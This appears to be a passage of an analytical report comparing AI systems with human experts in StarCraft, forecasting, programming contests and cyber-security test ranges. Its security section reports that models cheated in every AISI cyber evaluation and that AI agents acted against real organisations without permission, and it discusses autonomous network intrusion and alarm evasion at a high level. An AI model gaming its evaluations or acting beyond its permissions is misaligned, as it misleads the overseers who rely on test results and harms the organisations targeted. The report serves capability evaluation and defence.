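DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than Komincz's 390. Critics replied that the average was misleading. Professionals click repeatedly out of habit, so many of their actions accomplish nothing, while AlphaStar's clicks were precise. Its rate also rose far above human levels in the fights that decided games. It was limited to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute, but it could use most of them within a single second. It could also see everything visible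 to its units at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map.

In a live game in January 2019, Komincz beat a version of AlphaStar that had to use the camera. He kept landing a small force behind its base, and each time AlphaStar pulled its whole army back to respond. That version had trained for less time, so the camera may not explain the loss, and the repeated mistake looks more like a blind spot.

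For the final version, DeepMind consulted Wünsch and allowed only 22 actions in any five seconds, less than half the earlier number. AlphaStar also had to view the map through the game's camera. Playing anonymously online in 2019, it reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's factions and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. This shows that speed wasn't the whole explanation, but not that AlphaStar could beat the world's best players under these limits. In DeepMind's own tests, tighter limits on actions clearly weakened the program, but looser ones did not strengthen it, possibly because it then practised fighting at the expense of strategy.

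The critics were right that the 2018 matches gave little evidence of whether AlphaStar was the better strategist. But nobody limits how fast a company's software may act, so in a technological contest that rewards quick reactions, speed gives a company a real advantage, just as a better plan does.

### Forecasting

Much of what forecasters need to know may be impossible to know in advance, even though no opponent is trying to fool them. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants on the forecasting website Metaculus had estimated the chances of events such as an American state restricting new data centres. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the spring cup, the AI company Preseen had finished third, according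 to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen.

The winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. He finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He and the start-ups all rely on large language models that other companies spent huge sums to train. His win therefore shows that a small competitor can do well once it can rent a strong model, but not that building a forecasting system from scratch is cheap.

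The cup is open to anyone, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. A stricter test compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus, called Pros, with those of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question, where a negative number means that the Pros did better:

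| Season | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the AI team gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. At the summer score of −0.26, the difference is under half a percent. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be the better one. Four of the ten Pros beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its Pros by mid-2027.

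The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) similarly found no statistically significant difference between the best AI system, from Cassi AI, and superforecasters (p = 0.41). Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and ForecastBench is the institute's own benchmark.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The firm sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections are strong. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, and experiments show that teams do better. Good Judgment adds that the Pros had won every Metaculus season "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results no longer support that claim.

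Its remaining objection is that AI systems may copy the prediction-market prices they are shown. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the prices and found that none clearly beat them after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat the prices either.

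### How much room is left above the best humans

A common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In late 2025, superforecasters scored about 0.081 on ForecastBench. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 91 percent sure of one answer to every question would get about that score.

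So the scores leave much room for improvement in principle, but nobody knows how much of it a better forecaster could achieve. Some questions are close to coin flips, and even an ideal forecaster would average 0.25 on those. If no entrant can beat the market price, the price may already reflect most of what anyone can know, or the AI systems may rely on it too heavily to show whether better forecasts are possible.

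Betting profits could help settle this, but the most striking example is weak evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, a gambler with no skill has at most a one in 55,000 chance of multiplying money that much, but The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket, so luck could explain the gain. FutureSearch, another AI start-up, reported a 6 percent gain on $100,000 between June and September. That is more typical of what a skilled trader might earn, but the period is too short to rule out luck.

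A study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that human superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. This counts against a strict version of Barak and Edelman's argument that better reasoning stops helping as the horizon grows, though 300 days is still short compared with the time a company needs to build a new kind of chip. The Metaculus Cup provides no evidence about longer horizons, because its questions resolve within months. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

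AI can also be more useful than an equally accurate human team. A superforecaster team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A firm could ask for AI forecasts on thousands of decisions too small to justify hiring people.

Many of those decisions depend on conditional questions, such as how a rival would respond if the firm cut its prices. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

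## Programming contests under equal rules

AI systems have competed against people in several programming contests, with the same problems and the same deadline. A computer tests every answer, so contestants learn within minutes whether they were right, whereas forecasters may wait months. Most of the evidence comes from the Japanese platform AtCoder, which invited 24 finalists to Tokyo in 2026, twelve for each of two divisions.

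### Two kinds of problem

An algorithm problem has an exact answer. The contestant's program must produce the right output on the judges' tests within a time limit, or it scores no points.

A heuristic problem is one whose perfect answer nobody can find in practice. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025) gives an example from a past AtCoder contest, in which contestants had to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route that serves them. The roughly 10^200 combinations are far too many for any computer to check. The score depends on how short the route is, so contestants can keep improving their programs until time runs out. A common technique is simulated annealing, in which a program makes random changes to a solution and keeps those that improve it. It also keeps some that make the solution worse, mostly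 early on, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one.

Heuristic problems are the better test of the ability to work without tiring. AtCoder's short heuristic contests last four to six hours, and its long ones last about 200 to 370 hours, according to the list of past contests in *ALE-Bench* (2025).

### From 21st place to first

ALE-Bench is a set of 40 past heuristic problems that Sakana AI assembled with AtCoder. Ordinary language models with four hours to refine their programs did about as well as the median human participant. ALE-Agent, which Sakana AI built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the top 6.8 percent. It received written advice on expert techniques and generated many different solutions instead of polishing one. In live contests in 2025, it placed 154th and then, in May, 21st among more than 1,000 people.

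Sakana AI attributed the 21st place partly to the number of attempts its agent could make. In four hours, a person might revise a program a dozen times at most, while an AI system can make about 100 revisions, and ALE-Agent also produced hundreds or thousands of candidate solutions. But the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, misjudged how long its own code would take to run, and kept working on parts that barely affected the score. It also struggled in two-week contests. At that stage, being able to work without tiring helped more in short contests than in long ones, because people made better use of the extra days.

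The 2025 world final lasted ten hours. OpenAI's model led for most of that time and lost first place only at the last moment, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Dębiak finished with about 1.81 trillion points and the model with 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5 percent. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that he had apparently hardly slept during three days of competitions. The margin is a poor measure of the difference in skill, because points in a heuristic contest aren't proportional to skill. The late lead change is better evidence that the two were close to even over ten hours.

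ALE-Agent first won that December, in the four-hour contest against 804 people. Contestants had to plan which machines to upgrade and when, in a system where some machines made apples, others made those machines, and so on. Sakana AI reports that the agent submitted nothing for two hours and then went straight into first place. It competed for the lead with a programmer known as yosupo until about two and a half hours into the contest, then stayed ahead until the end.

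Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, thought the main difficulty was choosing which machines to invest in, since small changes to a plan rarely lead from one good overall strategy to another. Both ALE-Agent and yosupo got around this by rebuilding large parts of the plan at once. Iwata thought ALE-Agent had previously ranked high by implementing the expected methods very well, but went beyond them this time. So the agent won with both a better method and more attempts, though the attempts probably helped it find the method. The human contestants also had an advantage in numbers, because the agent had to beat the best of 804 independent tries.

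### A lead of a few days

For the 2026 heuristic final, the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans succeed. As 안 explains in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* for the Korean broadcaster SBS, contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 target levels of brightness. They could change the components at most 200 times, or about twice per target, so they could not rebuild the grid for each one. They needed a layout that a change or two could adjust to many different levels.

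After two days, OpenAI's system had nearly the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score. But a human had briefly led on the second day, and scores on a problem like this can jump when someone finds the right layout, so the sevenfold gap doesn't mean that the system was seven times as good.

Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would need at least a few more days to catch up with the AI, but he warned that this was only a rough guess. If he is right, the lead is large but people can close it by working longer. AtCoder could test this by letting finalists continue after the deadline and recording whether their scores reach the AI's or level off below it. The contest can't show how much better the AI might have done on a problem with more room for improvement, because its score was already close to the maximum.

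A lead of a few days is enough to win a two-day contest, or to repair a software flaw before an attacker uses it, but it matters little to a firm whose product stays on sale for five years. Short leads can add up when each task builds on the one before. Suppose an AI system takes two days per task and people take five. After a year, the AI has completed about 182 tasks. People have completed 73, which the AI had done by day 146, so the three-day lead on one task has grown to 219 days. The lead grows this much only if the tasks all depend on thinking, with no long experiments or deliveries that slow both sides equally.

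### Seven hours and five problems

The algorithm final was the next day. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the points for each problem, and press accounts fill in how the contest went:

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved it quickly | one was faster than the AI |
| B | 900 | solved it quickly | at least one solved it |
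| C | 1,500 | solved it quickly | nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | took about three hours | at least one solved it |
| E | 2,500 | took nearly six hours, with five wrong attempts | nobody solved it |

The system scored all 8,300 points. The Chinese programmer tour1st came second with 4,300. Those points must have come from problems A, B and D, since no human solved C or E.

Two hours into the contest, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). If it had stopped then, with 3,300 points, it would have finished behind tour1st. Solving D put it ahead an hour later, and solving E extended the lead to 4,000 points. The system was impressively fast on the first three problems, but it won because it kept making progress on the other two.

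Repeated attempts don't always lead to progress, since a system that lacks a necessary idea can keep failing in the same way. Dębiak said during the final that AI had moved past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was completely helpless. This change matters for technological work, where the first approach to a hard problem seldom succeeds, but the evidence for it here comes from two problems on one afternoon.

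Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program around it that scales up test-time compute. It had no internet access. He didn't describe in detail what it did during the hours it spent on D and E, but other teams have explained how their own systems work. ALE-Agent writes several programs at once, summarises what worked, and uses the summary to write the next ones. The test-time procedure that Ginsburg reports is similar. Both methods get more out of failed attempts than asking the same question again would.

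The scoring also rewarded persistence. Each wrong attempt added a five-minute penalty that counted only in tie-breaks, so the system's five errors on problem E barely hurt its standing. A company that shipped five faulty versions of a product would suffer much more.

The system quickly solved problem C, which no human finalist solved, but spent three hours on D, which at least one person solved. Different problems are evidently difficult for people and AI, so a person might still contribute to a team with an AI that is much stronger overall. No finalist solved E either, but both C and E were within human reach, because the organisers needed correct solutions to judge the answers. The finalists may just have needed more than seven hours.

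The order among the human finalists was fairly unpredictable. According to AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026), tour1st had qualified in joint eighth place and hoped only to "Reach Top 11". Solving one more problem can move a finalist from the middle of the table to the top. Luck explains the AI's win less well, because a human would have had to solve all five problems faster than it did to beat it.

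The improvement was also very recent. OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division in 2025. In April 2026, three months before the final, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote that the strongest AI systems still fell short of the best human competitors. Minaiev said that six months earlier OpenAI's system could not have solved most of the final's problems.

### What was equal and what wasn't

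The two sides had the same problem statements and deadlines. In both heuristic finals, contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, which limited them to about 120 in ten hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) also specifies that the final ranking comes from running each contestant's last valid submission on inputs not used for the provisional ranking, so a contestant could not win by fitting a program to the provisional tests.

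heise online reports that everyone in the 2025 final worked on identical hardware provided by AtCoder. That presumably refers to the machines that ran the submitted programs, since a model like OpenAI's needs a data centre. It is still an important form of equality, because OpenAI's computers could help the model design a better program but could not make that program run faster once submitted.

Contestants had very unequal computing power for designing programs. ALE-Agent called language models an average of 20 times a minute during the contest it won. The limit on submissions doesn't restrict this design work, because contestants can test programs privately before submitting them. An AI system can run many such tests at once, while a person has to think about one or two ideas at a time. In the two-day final, nobody could submit between 22:00 and 08:00. If the AI kept computing during those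 ten hours while its opponents slept, it also had much more working time than they did.

ALE-Agent cost $1,300 to run for four hours, about as much as two programmers paid $150 an hour would for the same time. Almost any company could afford that, so the contest wasn't a case of a rich competitor outspending a poor one. Minaiev didn't give a cost when he described OpenAI's system. If it ran on a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, many rivals could do the same once they had a comparable model, but far fewer could if it needed a large part of a data centre.

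Minaiev's remark about the system of six months earlier suggests that the model itself had improved, because OpenAI already had plenty of computers then. But he has an interest in that explanation, and he didn't compare the two systems using the same amount of computing. Ginsburg's results separate the two effects more clearly. On the 2025 informatics olympiad, extra training on programming problems added 161 points to the small model's score, about as much as the 177 points the test-time procedure added.

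OpenAI sponsored both finals, so it had an interest in how they went. But AtCoder set the problems and judged the answers, and the humans competed in public for prize money, including an extra 600,000 yen in 2026 for anyone who won the division and beat the AI. The sponsorship is therefore a weak reason to doubt the scores. A bigger concern is that OpenAI could choose which contests to enter.

### University teams and school pupils

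The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three students who share one computer. At its 2025 world finals in Baku, 139 teams had five hours for twelve problems. The ICPC (2025) scoreboard shows that the winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven, the last of them two minutes before the end. OpenAI's models solved all twelve and Google's solved ten. Both companies' models solved the one problem that no university team solved.

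OpenAI used an ensemble of models. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. The models could run and test their code but had no internet access, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI says it didn't train its systems specifically for such contests. If so, the results are better evidence of general programming ability than a specialised system's would be.

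At the 2026 informatics olympiad for school pupils, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human. Ginsburg reports that the model worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the pupils. Unlike OpenAI's systems, it was a specialised entry. Two years earlier, OpenAI's system had narrowly missed a bronze medal at the same event.

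A second company, Nvidia, passed the best humans at one major contest within weeks of OpenAI's wins at another. The pupils it beat aren't as strong as AtCoder's finalists, so this doesn't mean Nvidia had caught up with OpenAI. But it makes a long monopoly on superhuman contest programming look unlikely. At the ICPC, where OpenAI and Google faced the same problems, OpenAI solved only two more than Google.

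### Work without a scoreboard

The best AI systems probably now have a decisive advantage over unaided people in programming contests of up to two days. They have won few contests, but the margins in the 2026 AtCoder finals were large, and more money would not have helped a human finalist much. How far this advantage extends to the work of a software company is less clear.

AI systems in programming contests rely heavily on automatic scoring, which lets them discard a thousand bad programs with little effort. A company that wants to improve a hospital's booking system has no such score. Faster booking may cause more missed appointments, and the staff may not notice for months. Someone also has to decide first what the program should do, which the problem setter does in a contest.

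The contests also start from nothing and end within days, so nobody has to understand code that a colleague wrote ten years ago or live with a shortcut taken in the first hour. A working program also needs more work before it can be released as software that people use. The two-week contests in which ALE-Agent struggled in 2025 would at least test whether newer systems can keep improving over a longer period.

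The contestants can't interfere with one another either. Dębiak couldn't hire OpenAI's engineers, copy its program or persuade AtCoder to change the task halfway through. A more realistic test would give two teams the same vague customer request, several months and a fixed budget, and let the customer change the request after seeing the first version. The less capable team might win that test by asking the customer better questions.

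## Computer security: contests, test ranges and real defences

Computer security comes closer than any other commercial field to a pure test of intelligence and patience. Finding a flaw in a program takes a computer, a copy of the program and a lot of thought. A failed attempt usually sets the attacker back little, and one success may be enough, so by the repeated-attempts formula the advantage goes to whoever can keep trying. Money also protects the richer side less than usual, because a company can spend a thousand times more than its attackers and still be breached through one flaw that nobody noticed.

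In security, unlike at AtCoder, the two sides act against each other. A defender can fix a flaw while an attacker is still looking for it, or notice the attacker and cut off access. But most of the available evidence comes from tests with no active defender.

### Hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to recover hidden pieces of text, called flags, which prove that they solved a challenge. The training company Hack The Box ran one for people and AI agents in April 2025. Five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of 20 challenges, and the best of them finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), most of the challenges were simple, and people did far better than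 the AI agents on the ones with several steps.

The company's NeuroGrid contest that November was larger and harder, with 36 professional-grade challenges and a 72-hour limit. 958 human teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. The ratio fell to 2.3 among the top 10 percent of teams and 1.69 among the top 5 percent. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

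The figure of 3.2 exaggerates the typical gap. Hack The Box averaged the ratios for individual challenges, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose 50 percent of AI teams and 40 percent of human teams solve one challenge, while 5 percent and 1 percent solve another. The average ratio is about 3.1, although AI teams solve only a third more challenges overall. More than half of the human teams also solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI-assisted ones. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI-assisted teams solved 27 percent of the set and the human teams 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7.

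The human team's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. There were eight times as many human teams, so if both groups had been equally good, the best team would have been human 89 percent of the time. No AI-assisted team solved any of three particular challenges, but the number of teams could partly explain this too. If one team in a hundred can solve a given challenge, 120 teams will all miss it about 30 percent of the time.

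The AI teams in NeuroGrid had human oversight, so the contest didn't test AI on its own, though some of the humans did very little. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes finishing fifth among the AI entrants without solving any challenge by hand. 0ca started the agents, watched them, and encouraged them to try something new when they gave up too early. The agents therefore still relied on a person for some of the persistence.

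Good operators got much more out of AI than weak ones did. Among the top 5 percent, AI-assisted teams solved challenges about four times as fast as human teams, though if Hack The Box applied that cut-off within each group, only six AI-assisted teams were included. Lower-ranked AI-assisted teams were 12.5 percent slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, according to SecurityBrief UK. For the whole field, Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43 percent faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Hack The Box used median times, and a few very slow solutions could make AI-assisted teams slower on average even if their median time was faster.

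By 2026, AI systems in major hacking contests were competing against people who also used AI. At Codegate, held in Seoul in July, an AI entrant reached the final for the first time and placed 18th in the general division. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that combining several AI models decided who won. At another Hack The Box event that year, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the number of teams completing every challenge rose from three to 15 in a year. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused this, since the strongest teams were the most likely to bring them and the challenges had also changed. These contests suggest that until mid-2026 a skilled person directing AI competed better than AI alone.

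### From planted weaknesses to a hardened network

Contest challenges mostly test one skill at a time, but breaking into a company takes many steps in the right order. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

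| Published | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
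| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The small differences in the spring results are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another, because two equally capable models would differ by at least three solutions out of ten roughly a quarter of the time. In an earlier test, GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in only two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial success. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

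AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these ranges, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. On its shorter tasks, AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens, to compare models from different years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under this limit, and the sixth every time without it. The newest models gain the most from a larger token budget, much as an extra piece in handicap chess is worth more to a better player. A richer rival with a weak model can buy more computing power but will gain less from it.

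Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A security company helped to build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The range has stronger security controls, and its builders didn't plant any route to the goal. The models received only an objective. They had to form and test hypotheses about how the systems behaved, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

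Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The more capable model was also cheaper, so a competitor with less money could have afforded more runs with it. Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that success is nearly certain, because a model with a 78 percent chance of success would do the same one time in twenty. But the change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is far too large to be luck. Running Sol again only produced more failures, which supports the earlier point about correlated attempts.

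### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of the Windows security features. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) accurately describes the result as a successful attack on a more secure network without human help. However, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. AISI plans to correct this error and to test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

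The lack of active defenders probably matters most. AISI's spring ranges didn't penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5 percent chance of an alarm that ended the attack, only 19 percent of attacks would go undetected. A model that now succeeds six times in ten would then succeed about once in nine, though a model that had to avoid alarms might learn to work more quietly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of the company's 22 narrow challenges at least once. Some of those challenges test evasion, but success on separate tasks is weaker evidence than staying unnoticed through a whole attack.

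Some of the omissions make the range harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy had none of the old equipment or employees reusing passwords that an ordinary company has. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warns that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

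AISI also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some recorded successes may reflect skill at getting around the test. Zero Energy is good evidence that capability can defeat a fixed defence, but it doesn't show that capability gives a decisive advantage over a defender who responds.

### Real software and real attacks

On real products, the Astra models' lead over their predecessor is smaller. Irregular also tests whether models can find unknown flaws in existing software and hardware and use them to reach a set goal. Irregular reports these success rates:

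| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Still, the two models that scored zero and 100 percent on Zero Energy scored 17 and 39 percent on hard challenges involving real products. Each completed solution also shows only that a model reached one goal, not how many other flaws it missed.

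Defenders have begun to use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses. In 2026, AISI, a government security institute, spent two weeks using several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems. Because AISI presumably runs its systems more carefully than most organisations do, this result suggests that AI would find many more problems elsewhere, though one case is not enough to estimate how many.

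The number of flaws an AI system reports is a poor measure of its value, because somebody has to check each one. Suppose a model reports 1,000 suspected flaws, of which one in five is real, and the software's maintainers can check ten a day. They need 100 working days to confirm the 200 real flaws. If a better model finds the same 200 with only 50 false reports, they need 25 days. The greater capability saves the defender 75 days, even though it finds no new flaws. False reports matter less to an attacker, who can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

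In actual attacks, persistence currently seems to matter more than intelligence. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months together, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the increase may come from victims paying more attention to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers' automated tools mostly look for basic mistakes, such as default passwords and badly configured systems, and don't rely on new flaws. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* summarises the NCSC's view that the new elements were the attacks' speed, persistence and low cost. AI agents also acted against real organisations without permission in 2026, once during an AISI test.

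Attackers don't yet need anything like GPT-6 Astra's ability to do research. In the NCSC's annual report for the twelve months to August 2026, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A program of modest ability can try such routes continuously against thousands of organisations and succeed against the careless ones. Capability should matter much more when the target is one particular well-run organisation.

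### When both sides have the same model

It might seem that if attackers and defenders use the same AI, its effects cancel out. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws. Each side searches it independently and has the same chance p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs whatever it finds, and the attacker needs one flaw that the defender missed. The attacker's chance is

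1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20

| Chance of finding any given flaw (p) | Attacker finds one that the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |

As AI improves on both sides, it first helps the attacker, because each side finds many flaws but the defender still misses some. Further improvement helps the defender, because few flaws remain unrepaired. Nobody has measured p, the chance of finding a given flaw, for current models on ordinary software. Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws they start with, for instance by removing parts of a program that few people use.

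The assumption of independent searches is doubtful if both sides run the same model, since they will tend to miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, where both searches would find exactly the same flaws, a defender who searches first and repairs every flaw it finds leaves nothing for an attacker with the same model and computing power. A software company can search first because it has the program before anyone else. An attacker can still get further by using more computing power on one target, and AISI's results show that extra computing power helps.

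Defenders have another advantage when they have the source code, the readable text from which a program is built, because an attacker usually has to study a commercial product from the outside. If source code raises the defender's chance of finding any given flaw to 90 percent while the attacker's stays at 50 percent, the attacker's chance of success in the same calculation falls from 99.7 to 64 percent, a large improvement that still leaves the defender unsafe. The advantage disappears with open-source software, which both sides can read. It is also of little use to a hospital that runs a supplier's product, because the hospital doesn't have the source code and must wait for the supplier to fix flaws.

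A defender has to repair a flaw as well as find it. Suppose attacker and defender start searching on the same day and both find a flaw after 20 days, and the defender then takes 30 more days to write, test and install a repair. The system is exposed from day 20 to day 50. If AI lets both sides find the flaw in one day, the defender finishes on day 31, but the system is still exposed for 30 days. Faster searching also turns up more flaws each year, so there will be more periods of exposure. The defender gains from AI only if it also shortens the repair, or if the defender starts searching earlier. Haigh advises organisations to identify and fix flaws within hours rather than days.

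Old systems are the worst case because some can't be repaired at all, however capable the defender's AI is. The supplier may have stopped making updates, or a factory may be unable to stop a machine long enough to install one. The NCSC advises owners to take systems offline if they can't scan, update or monitor them properly. That works when the machine doesn't need the network, but a utility that runs its equipment remotely would have to pay for a replacement. Raw resources therefore matter again, and a defender who can afford new equipment has an advantage.

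### Which side gains

The argument that AI favours attackers is strongest in the near term. Attackers can adopt a new model the day they get access to it, while defenders have to deal with contracts, testing procedures and years of neglected equipment. Mathur doubts that the remaining barriers, such as developers' safeguards and the difficulty of getting inside a network, will do much to stop a real attack. Attackers also don't have to wait long for good tools, since AISI found that two leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

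The argument that AI will favour defenders concerns the longer term. The NCSC expects AI to eventually be the best defence against AI-driven attacks, though defensive programmes need time to mature. Barak and Edelman's software with mathematically proven security would shift the balance much further towards defenders, because the part covered by the proof would have no flaws for an attacker to find. Testing is also cheap for defenders. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a company could have an AI system attack the company's own network every month for about $2,000 a year, if the model's developer allowed this use. The company would still have to pay people to fix the flaws that the tests found.

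Both views could be right if attackers gain for some years and well-funded defenders recover later. The outcome would also differ between organisations. A large software company can search its products for flaws before release and issue fixes quickly. A small town council with one technician may fall further behind each time models improve, because it can't act on the warnings it already gets.

A gap in capability is dangerous partly because the weaker side may not notice it. A defender who had tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no way in and might have concluded that the network was safe. An attacker with GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in every completed run. Spending more on tests with the older model would have made the defender more confident without revealing the problem.

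A defender can protect itself without matching the attacker's intelligence. The NCSC recommends limiting how often anyone can make requests and setting up decoys that no legitimate user would touch. Both measures hinder attackers who rely on many attempts. An attacker who needs 3,000 attempts finishes in about two days at one attempt a minute, but takes 300 days at ten attempts a day. Each attempt also adds to the risk of touching a decoy. A more capable attacker needs fewer attempts, so these measures work best against persistent tools that look only for basic mistakes.

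## Mathematics and AI research: work that needs thought and computing

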